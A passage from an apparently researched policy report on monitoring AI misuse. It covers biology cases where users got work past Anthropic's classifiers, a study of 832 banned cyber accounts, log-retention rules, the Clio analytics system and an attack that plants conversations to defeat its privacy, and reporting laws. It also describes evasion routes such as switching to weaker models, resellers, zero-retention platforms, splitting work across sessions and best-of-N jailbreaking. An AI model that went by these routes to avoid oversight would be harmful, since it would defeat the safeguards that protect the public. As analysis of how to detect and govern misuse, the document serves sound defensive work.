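| Redesigned toxins | Not stated; the bans were for use from an unsupported region | Not stated, but long enough for quarterly reports | Largely let it through |

The investigation of the chikungunya application led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in May, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results. By then the documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, the opposite of the kind of change that had first caused alarm.

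The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited, mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer of a reseller had Opus 5 write an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the doses. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus by removing a gene that disables the immune response. Someone who wanted to strengthen a virus could use the same knowledge. The classifier also allowed the venom and toxin projects, because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new compounds with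 possible medical uses.

Ortutay's report for the Associated Press said Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. That description fits the original chikungunya application well, but in three of the five cases Anthropic banned the users only after its classifiers had let most or all of the work through. The company also didn't establish what the scientists intended. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said of the chikungunya project to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read Anthropic's report before publication, told Volz that the users were "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic's published evidence doesn't support that much certainty. The company withheld the institutions,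 countries and some of the techniques, so outsiders can't check either man's assessment.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a classifier can't recognise intent in advanced biology, and that providers should offer the strongest capabilities only to users they have vetted. By 2025 Anthropic was already manually vetting the users it exempted from some classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and how well it protected information. But such vetting would shut out capable researchers without a recognised institution.

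### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of cyber misuse than case reports, which focus on unusual incidents. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 after automatic safeguards and human investigators found them. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

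They also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. Because the score adds these parts instead of multiplying them, an account with working malware still gets a substantial score when nobody has found a victim. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry defenders, and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

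About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network), but those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may explain part of this rise. Their selection of accounts could explain more of it, because they included only those Anthropic had enough detail about, and investigators may record more detail about dangerous accounts. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they can't establish this from a selected subset of banned accounts.

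The study is more useful for deciding what to look for. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly (0.27) with its risk score. One espionage campaign received the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because Claude carried out many stages of the attack in sequence and made decisions along the way. A system that judges requests one at a time could easily miss this pattern, and Anthropic is now developing signals for long chains of autonomous action.

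### Missed cases and users who leave

The case reports and the study both begin with accounts that Anthropic caught, so they can't show how many violations it missed. Reviewing a random sample of exchanges could in principle give an estimate, but if one exchange in a million is forbidden, reviewers would have to read about a million to expect one case, and they would have to recognise it.

A provider can instead plant violations and count how many its system finds. Anthropic did something like this by accident when its own testers, unaware that the nuclear classifier was running, sent Claude dangerous questions and the classifier flagged them. Such tests measure how well a classifier catches the violations testers think of, but give less information about whether it would catch a patient specialist who describes a weapons project as something else.

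Providers also lose sight of users who leave. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, in discussing the 832 accounts, that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or another company. Some of the users in the September report already used other models. The Chinese researcher planning air-defence suppression ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the platform behind the chikungunya application sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could describe that arrangement in detail partly because the platform's developers had used Claude to write much of the code for it. If they had used another model, Anthropic might have seen only that the requests stopped.

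## How long are usage records kept, and what does privacy law allow?

An investigator who suspects an account can review only the conversations the provider still stores. Large US providers often keep business customers' conversations for 30 days. They may keep a conversation for two years if a classifier flagged it at the time, and they keep nothing if the customer has zero data retention.

### Ordinary and flagged records

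OpenAI can keep its API abuse logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic deletes API requests and answers within 30 days, but keeps flagged ones for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* It used to keep flagged business requests for only 90 days, the period given in its *Data input controls and audit*. Anthropic keeps consumer chats until the user deletes them, then has 30 days to remove them from its systems. Its *How long do you store my data?* gives the same limits for flagged consumer chats, up to two years for the chats and seven for their scores.

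Google stores much less by default. For most of its own models, it logs a business customer's prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and it keeps them for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging, whatever they use the models for.

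Microsoft automatically reviews traffic to the OpenAI models it hosts, without storing it, and saves a sample for its staff only when it detects signs of abuse. OpenAI cannot see this material. Microsoft's documentation gives no retention period, but an answer on the company's help forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), gave a period of up to 30 days.

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Who can avoid storage |
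|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Approved customers |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | Customers with a zero-retention agreement |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Customers the model's developer approves |
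| AWS, Claude Fable models | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Customers eligible for Anthropic's enterprise scheme |
| Microsoft, models it hosts | Not stored for abuse monitoring | A sample; no period given | Approved customers |

### Zero data retention

OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their content out of its abuse logs. With Modified Abuse Monitoring, customers can still use features that save their conversations. Zero data retention also turns off some of that storage. Both options exclude only content, so OpenAI may still keep account data and classifier results.

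Classifiers still check each request as it passes through, so the provider can block an answer or suspend an account. But the provider can't go back and read a request after processing it.

Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI retains images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings, because US law requires it to report them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several features that a customer has to turn off to reach zero retention. Gemini models cache data for up to 24 hours by default. The Deep Research agent stores its sessions for seven days, and the customer can shorten that period only by deleting them.

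### Stricter rules for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as an ordinary option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions released in November. The company keeps users' requests to these models and the models' answers for at least 30 days, or has a cloud company do so.

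Google Cloud logs all traffic to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. In August, this logging tier did not yet include the OpenAI models. Only one of Google's own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, is subject to a comparable rule, and Google stores those logs inside the customer's cloud environment.

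OpenAI promised in August to keep offering zero data retention for its leading models. It can withdraw the option from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, so a customer that is misusing the model would know to stop before retention begins.

Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' access to Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*). Anthropic has since let eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers can now keep the records on their own servers.

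Who holds a Fable record depends on where the customer bought access. AWS passed the data to Anthropic in June, but now keeps and reviews it without sharing it. Google Cloud requires customers to allow data sharing with Anthropic for Fable 5. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data. If a group split its work between AWS and Microsoft's cloud, AWS would hold part of the evidence and Anthropic the rest, and it may be that neither would see enough to become suspicious.

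### How much of a long operation survives

If an operation lasts 120 days, the provider discovers it on the last day, and logs are kept for 30 days, only the last quarter of the record survives, plus anything a classifier flagged earlier. Providers often learn of misuse after the operation ends, for example from a victim or another company, and they lose another day of evidence for each day of delay. The table assumes that the operation was equally active throughout and that no classifier flagged anything.

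| Logs last | Found on the last day | Found 20 days later | Found 60 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 8% | None |
| 90 days | 75% | 58% | 25% |
| 180 days | All | All | All |

The records that survive deletion are the most recent ones. By then, a group writing missile software may be correcting errors in code that looks like any other engineering, and the early conversations in which it described the missile may have been deleted. A classifier might have flagged some of those conversations so that they were kept, but a group that hides its purpose and splits its work across sessions does so partly to avoid being flagged.

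Keeping records for thirty days is more useful against misuse that involves many requests in a short time. In what Anthropic calls best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A few days of logs would usually be enough to detect this.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to usage logs that contain information about an identifiable person, as prompts often do. The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping this data, but under its storage limitation principle, a company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as it needs to for its stated purpose. Under the purpose limitation principle, the company also may not use the data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

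A provider can argue that detecting abuse is a legitimate purpose and that some abuse takes months to detect. It would then have to show why it needs to keep everyone's conversations for that long, when nearly all of them involve no abuse. Keeping only flagged conversations for two years is easier to defend than keeping all of them. Business customers also press for shorter retention, because they are usually responsible under the GDPR for the personal data they send to a provider.

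European courts have also been wary of laws that require blanket retention. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's communications metadata for six months to two years. A law requiring AI providers to log every user's requests would probably face a similar challenge, but the ruling does not directly govern what a company chooses to store for its own security.

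The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum retention period for the logs of systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in policing, border control and hiring. These systems must record events automatically, and both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

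Six months of logs would cover the whole 120-day operation, but the logs need not contain every request and answer. The Act also does not class a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require logs from a targeting system.

Ansari notes that privacy is a greater obstacle to monitoring inference than to monitoring training, because monitoring individual requests exposes users in a way that monitoring a training run does not. He also finds that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

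### China's minimum and maximum

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs cover network operation and security incidents, and need not include the text of conversations. Under the 2023 rules for public generative AI services, providers may not unlawfully keep prompts and usage records that identify a user, but if they discover illegal use, they must keep the relevant records and report it.

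Chinese providers normally have to label AI-generated content visibly. Under rules in force since September 2025, they may supply content without the visible label to a user who asks for it, but must keep a log of who received it for at least six months. A Chinese investigator can therefore expect to learn that an account was active in a given month, but not necessarily what its user asked.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

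A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers later argued that OpenAI was deleting conversations that could be evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

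The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI had never stored. In October Wang ended the general duty to keep conversations from after 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026 Stein upheld another order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

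For more than four months, a court order in a copyright case made OpenAI keep far more usage records than its policy allowed. OpenAI stored them separately and restricted access to a small legal and security team, so the order did not give its abuse investigators access to older records.

### The case for deleting quickly

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and companies paste in source code and unpublished accounts. Almost none of this involves forbidden use. In the earlier illustration, with a billion exchanges a day and one in a million forbidden, a 30-day log holds 30 billion exchanges, including 30,000 forbidden ones. Extending it to 120 days would add 90 billion exchanges, including 90,000 forbidden ones.

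Once a company deletes a record, thieves can't steal it and courts can't order the company to hand it over. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the dispute over newspaper articles may include some from users who were talking about something unrelated, such as a divorce. Foreign governments may also seek access to stored data, and even a company that keeps its promises can't guarantee what a court, a government or a new owner will do with its records.

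Intruders do steal data sent to AI services. The security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts to AI services and found three providers that intruders had breached, according to *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026). Within hours, someone tried to use Amazon cloud keys stolen from the prompts. McDaniel, whose employer sells tools for keeping such secrets out of prompts, concludes that zero data retention is a promise and not a technical control. Customers have to trust the provider to delete the data. An intruder who can read requests as they arrive doesn't need a log, but deletion still limits how much a thief can take at once.

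Retention can also drive customers to models that the provider cannot monitor. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that companies are looking to open models partly because they want guaranteed control of their data. If a bank moves its work to a model on its own machines, the provider can no longer store logs of that work or check it live.

### The investigators' reply

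Investigators need stored conversations mainly to find misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen credentials as another reason. A thief's requests may look harmless until someone compares them with the account owner's usual activity, and in this case the log also benefits the customer.

OpenAI accepts much of this argument in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), so the two companies disagree mainly about who should hold the records.

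Limiting who can read the logs also addresses part of the privacy objection. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. This protects users from curious employees, but a court could still order the company to hand over the conversations.

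The case for keeping records for 30 days in particular is weaker. Anthropic gives examples of attacks that need stored data to detect, but doesn't say how many cases it would have missed without that data. If the worst misuse unfolds slowly, the company's reasoning supports keeping records for much longer than a month.

### Keeping less, or keeping it elsewhere

A company that keeps only flagged material, as Google does for most of its models, avoids storing the conversations of almost all innocent users. But investigators then have no record of anything the classifier missed, or of the ordinary conversations around a flagged request, which might show whether it came from a weapons team or a novelist.

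A provider could instead delete the content and keep the metadata. It could then link accounts months later through shared payment cards or network addresses, but it couldn't establish what anyone asked for. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for seven years, but the conversation may be gone after two, and nobody can then check whether a high score was a false alarm. Keeping metadata also carries privacy risks. In its 2014 ruling, the EU court stressed that metadata can reveal people's habits, movements and relationships.

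Providers can also freeze an account's records once they suspect misuse. Under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, authorities can order a company to preserve specified data for up to 90 days, with possible renewals. Freezing doesn't affect other users' records, but it can't recover what the provider has already deleted. If the provider deletes logs after 30 days, an investigator who became suspicious on day 60 of the 120-day operation could save everything from day 30 onwards, or three quarters of the record.

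The newest schemes leave the records with the customer and let the provider's software search them. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to show them more. Anthropic's scheme scans a rolling window of traffic for activity such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends alerts to the customer's own reviewers.

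That works well when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them, but badly when the customer is breaking the rules. OpenAI would at least receive an alert and could suspend the account, though it might have to do so without reading any of the requests. Anthropic's enforcement systems also keep running, but under its scheme the people asked to investigate an alert work for the organisation under suspicion.

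## Can usage be reported in aggregate without exposing users?

A provider that won't let outsiders read its logs can still publish aggregate figures, such as the share of conversations about tax. These figures reveal much less about users than the conversations themselves, which can reveal personal details even after names are removed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), for example, researchers used a language model to predict users' demographic traits from anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

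The simplest way to produce totals is to count conversations in categories chosen beforehand, but then the provider finds only what it thought to look for. Anthropic built a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that finds the categories itself. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A small Claude model reads each one and answers set questions, such as what the user wants and which language they are writing in. It is instructed to leave out private details. In an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model summarised this as a request for a social media caption about digital marketing for small businesses.

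Another program converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. Clio groups the summaries by these numbers, so the caption request ends up with other caption requests. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. A model then grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the groups that fail. Clio also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, for example placing a group about captions under digital marketing. The analyst sees the titles, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

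### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar number of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers think this is partly because Claude wrote poorer test conversations about such subjects and some of the categories overlapped. But a regulator looking for forbidden use would care most about the harmful subjects.

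A privacy check of 5,000 real conversations at each stage found that about 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Such details appeared in about 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the final group descriptions. A language model did the grading. It had correctly graded 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of them with fictional private details added.

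Nobody tried to make Clio leak private information in these tests. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to do so on their own copy of the system. They mixed artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and played an outside attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, wanted to learn the disease, and could add conversations to the data. A minimum group size does not protect a patient if the attacker can add enough conversations to supply the rest of the group.

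When Clio ran on one family of open models, the attacker could name the disease with near certainty for 65% of the patients. When it ran on Claude models, the attacker could do this for 17% of them. That share fell to 2% when the data held 100,000 conversations, even though the attacker then knew five symptoms.

Clio's privacy grader did not flag any of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease in these experiments, and it gave more than half of them the top score. It often treated age, gender and illness as too general to identify anyone. Each is too general by itself, but someone who already knows a little about the patient can combine them to identify that person.

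### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic began letting outsiders use the system in 2026. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote their own questions, but Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations.

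Before publishing those results, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from them. The team couldn't identify anyone, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

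Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the reward. It doesn't publish a sample's dates until the study is over, random sampling would have to select the planted conversations, and its staff read every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

The Imperial audit doesn't settle this, because the team worked only from the published results and did not try to plant anything. The attack seems impractical for spying on users in bulk, but a government that wants to learn about one dissident may be willing to make thousands of attempts.

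### Differential privacy

Exact totals can also leak information by subtraction. Suppose Clio sorts 100 conversations by how frustrated the user was, reports 70% as low and 29% as medium, and hides the last category because it is too small. Anyone can work out that exactly one user was highly frustrated. Differential privacy prevents this kind of inference by adding random noise, and it sets a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one user. A procedure M has this property if

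Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S and every two collections of records, D and D′, that differ by one user's data. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one user can affect the result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, including one user changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. If ε is 25, the factor can be as large as 72 billion, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

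When each user can add at most one to a count, a standard differential privacy method at ε = 1 adds noise that keeps the published number within three of the true one about 95% of the time. This makes almost no difference to a count of 12,000, but it hides whether a count is zero or one. The privacy guarantee holds regardless of what an attacker already knows or how many conversations they plant. It weakens with repeated reports, because across two reports at ε = 1 on the same users, one user's data can change the probability of a given pair of results by a factor of up to about 7.4.

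Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a system like Clio with this kind of guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues attacked it with ε set to 25, which gives far weaker protection than most real uses would require. Even so, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise had made Urania name unrelated diseases.

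Noise also makes the results less useful to honest readers, and Urania covers fewer topics than a system without noise. Kairouz, who works at Google, helped write both the attack and Urania, but the weakness of Clio's grader doesn't depend on whether Urania is a good replacement. Researchers are still looking for a better balance between privacy and usefulness. *SHIP* (2026) presents another method with a proof of privacy and tests how well people can answer questions from its output at several values of ε.

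Google already uses differential privacy in a system for studying how people use AI tools on their devices. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that each device encrypts its data before uploading it. Google's servers can decrypt the data only inside protected hardware running approved programs, which add noise before releasing any result. Outsiders can check the programs' published code and a public record of which ones Google has approved.

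The guarantee covers each upload rather than each user, so frequent uploaders have less protection. The system also does not yet rule out leaks through indirect signs, such as how long a program takes to run.

### Why private totals hide a lone offender

Differential privacy protects an offender as well as it protects everyone else. Suppose an inspector has only a report with ε = 1 and wants to know whether a single user is designing a weapon. If the inspector's test detects that user 90% of the time, it misses them 10% of the time. With ε = 1, the chance of no alarm can be at most about 2.7 times higher when there is no such user, or about 27%. The test would therefore raise a false alarm at least about 73% of the time when nobody is designing a weapon.

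A minimum group size also hides rare uses. If one conversation in a million is forbidden and a group needs at least 50 conversations, Clio would need a sample of about 50 million before the forbidden ones could form their own group, and it would still have to group them together. Each study in the 2026 pilot used a sample 200 times smaller.

When Anthropic's investigators use Clio for safety work, they turn off some of its privacy protections. They drop the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and they can trace a group back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. These investigations are one way Anthropic finds misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation.

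In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexual role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it could group requests that a search for identical wording would have missed.

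Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude score conversations separately for signs of harm. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence. They also wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The method can reveal a common type of mistake, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

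### What the published figures can establish

Published totals measure common activities, and changes in them, well. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations every day and can follow usage by the hour. In the latest edition (June 2026), personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported on a separate Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, which found that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of those in Claude.

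OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI removed identifying details, used five classifiers to sort the conversations into fixed categories, and published only results covering at least 100 users. In a continuing series called Signals, OpenAI also compares usage between countries and, where its privacy thresholds allow, between regions such as US states.

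Comparing one company's figures with another's is harder. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) notes that Anthropic matched conversations to detailed work tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI matched them to broader work activities. Each company also used a different model for the matching. If legal work appeared more common on one service than another, the difference might come from how the conversations were matched.

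The false alarms that make rare misuse hard to investigate also distort published totals. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the conversations in a category and wrongly includes 1% of all other conversations. A category that makes up 20% of use would be reported as 19.8%, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but one that makes up 0.1% would be reported as about 1.1%, roughly eleven times its actual share.

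Clio's groups are a weak basis for counting harms. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and that its instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour, so Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". To measure how common something is, the company recommends fixed categories instead.

| Claim | Can published totals support it? |
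|---|---|
| A common activity makes up about a fifth of use | Yes, for the customers in the sample |
| An activity became more common after a certain date | Yes, if the provider kept the same method and sampled the same kinds of customers |
| Many accounts are running the same scheme | Yes, but investigators must confirm it from the accounts |
| One rare harm is twice as common as another | Only with a classifier whose error rates are known |
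| Nobody used the model for a forbidden purpose | No |

The last claim fails even when a sample contains no violations. If a perfect classifier checked 250,000 random conversations and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 12 in a million, at the 95% confidence level. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 12,000 violations a day.

The sample may also leave out the customers of most interest. The 2026 pilot covered no business accounts. The Economic Index includes API requests sent directly to Anthropic but not those sent through a cloud reseller. Claude's work for Maven on classified networks would not appear in either.

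### What an auditor would need

To confirm a published share, an outside auditor would need to know how much traffic the provider handled and which customers it left out. The auditor would also have to choose the random sample, or watch the provider do it, and see the exact questions the model answered about each conversation.

An auditor would then have to read some of the conversations. A random sample of about 1,000 would be enough to estimate a common category's share to within three percentage points. The auditor could read them on the provider's premises without taking copies, but this would still expose some users to a stranger. Using test conversations with known topics would avoid this exposure, but they might be easier to classify than real ones.

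The outside researchers in the pilot could not make such a check. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected bad phrasing had distorted them.

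An auditor would also want to see what the provider removed before publication. In the pilot, Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including some that described how users had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic has good reason not to publish those, but they are among the groups a regulator would most want to see.

Google's system gives outsiders stronger proof, but mainly of privacy. Cheu and colleagues explain that the approved settings include the amount of noise but need not specify exactly how a model processes each upload before the noise is added. An outsider could therefore confirm that Google had protected users' data without knowing whether the model had sorted it correctly. An auditor who also checked the sorting would still see only the records the provider supplied, and would need separate proof that those records were complete.

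## Who must report dangerous use to a government?

A provider that catches a customer designing missiles can usually close the account without telling anyone. The laws that do require reports cover the customer's identity, serious incidents, or suspicious use that may not have harmed anyone yet. Most new AI laws cover incidents. Reports of suspicious use would do more to enforce limits on use because they can arrive before the harm, but hardly any law outside China requires them.

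| | US federal law | US states | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | No general duty; ownership checks for some overseas data centres | No general duty | No duty in the AI Act | Providers must verify users' identity |
| Serious incidents | No duty specific to AI | California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours from 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models, "without undue delay" | Serious network security incidents, within hours |
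| Suspicious use | Child sexual abuse material | No general duty | Threats to life, if the service counts as a host | Illegal use of public AI services |

### Serious incidents

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and includes injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

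Congress has not passed an equivalent. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. One of those bills would require incident reports and outside audits.

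Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

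The missile group in Yemen would probably not have triggered any of these duties. Anthropic knew of no working weapon, so there was no harm to report. Anthropic published the case voluntarily.

Military use mostly falls outside these laws as well. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it doesn't require anyone to report an incident if an army's targeting system picks out the wrong building. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains covered. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public.

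### Cloud companies as record-keepers

A know-your-customer rule requires a business to identify its customers before or while serving them. Banks have long followed such rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending them to companies that rent out computing power. A cloud company would check a customer's directors and owners, ask broadly what the computing was for, and report customers who matched a government's description of high risk. The duty would start at roughly the amount of computing needed to train a model like GPT-4, so it would affect only a few customers. The proposal did not cover inference.

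*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies. They would record how much computing each customer used, compare it with what the customer had declared, and cut off customers who broke the rules. If a developer claimed to have trained several small models, for example, the cloud company could check whether its records looked more like the training of one large model. It would often keep these records to itself until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them.

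A company that only rents out machines already has much of this information. It knows the customer's name, payment details and network addresses, though a customer can fake many of these. It also knows which chips the customer rented, where and for how long, details that are very hard to fake. Power use and traffic between machines can indicate what kind of work the machines are doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the internet, unlike a service that answers the public's requests.

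According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can't check the details of a customer's work without seeing the customer's code or data, which it normally doesn't inspect. Some customers also use confidential computing, in which the hardware prevents even the machine's owner from seeing the data.

Suppose a customer rents 16 chips to run an open model on satellite pictures of damaged buildings. The cloud company would see a registered business, a region, a regular bill and probably signs of inference, but not whether the damage came from an earthquake or an air strike. It could ask, but Egan and Heim concede that a customer's account of its plans is hard to verify. The customer would also be far below the scale that either proposal targets.

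Ansari thinks the same duties could in principle cover inference, but says nobody has worked out how. A company training a large model makes one big, identifiable commitment, whereas API customers send huge numbers of small requests, many written by software. Ansari also notes the large AI providers' account checks fall short of the full identity check a regulator would expect.

### The US draft rule and what followed

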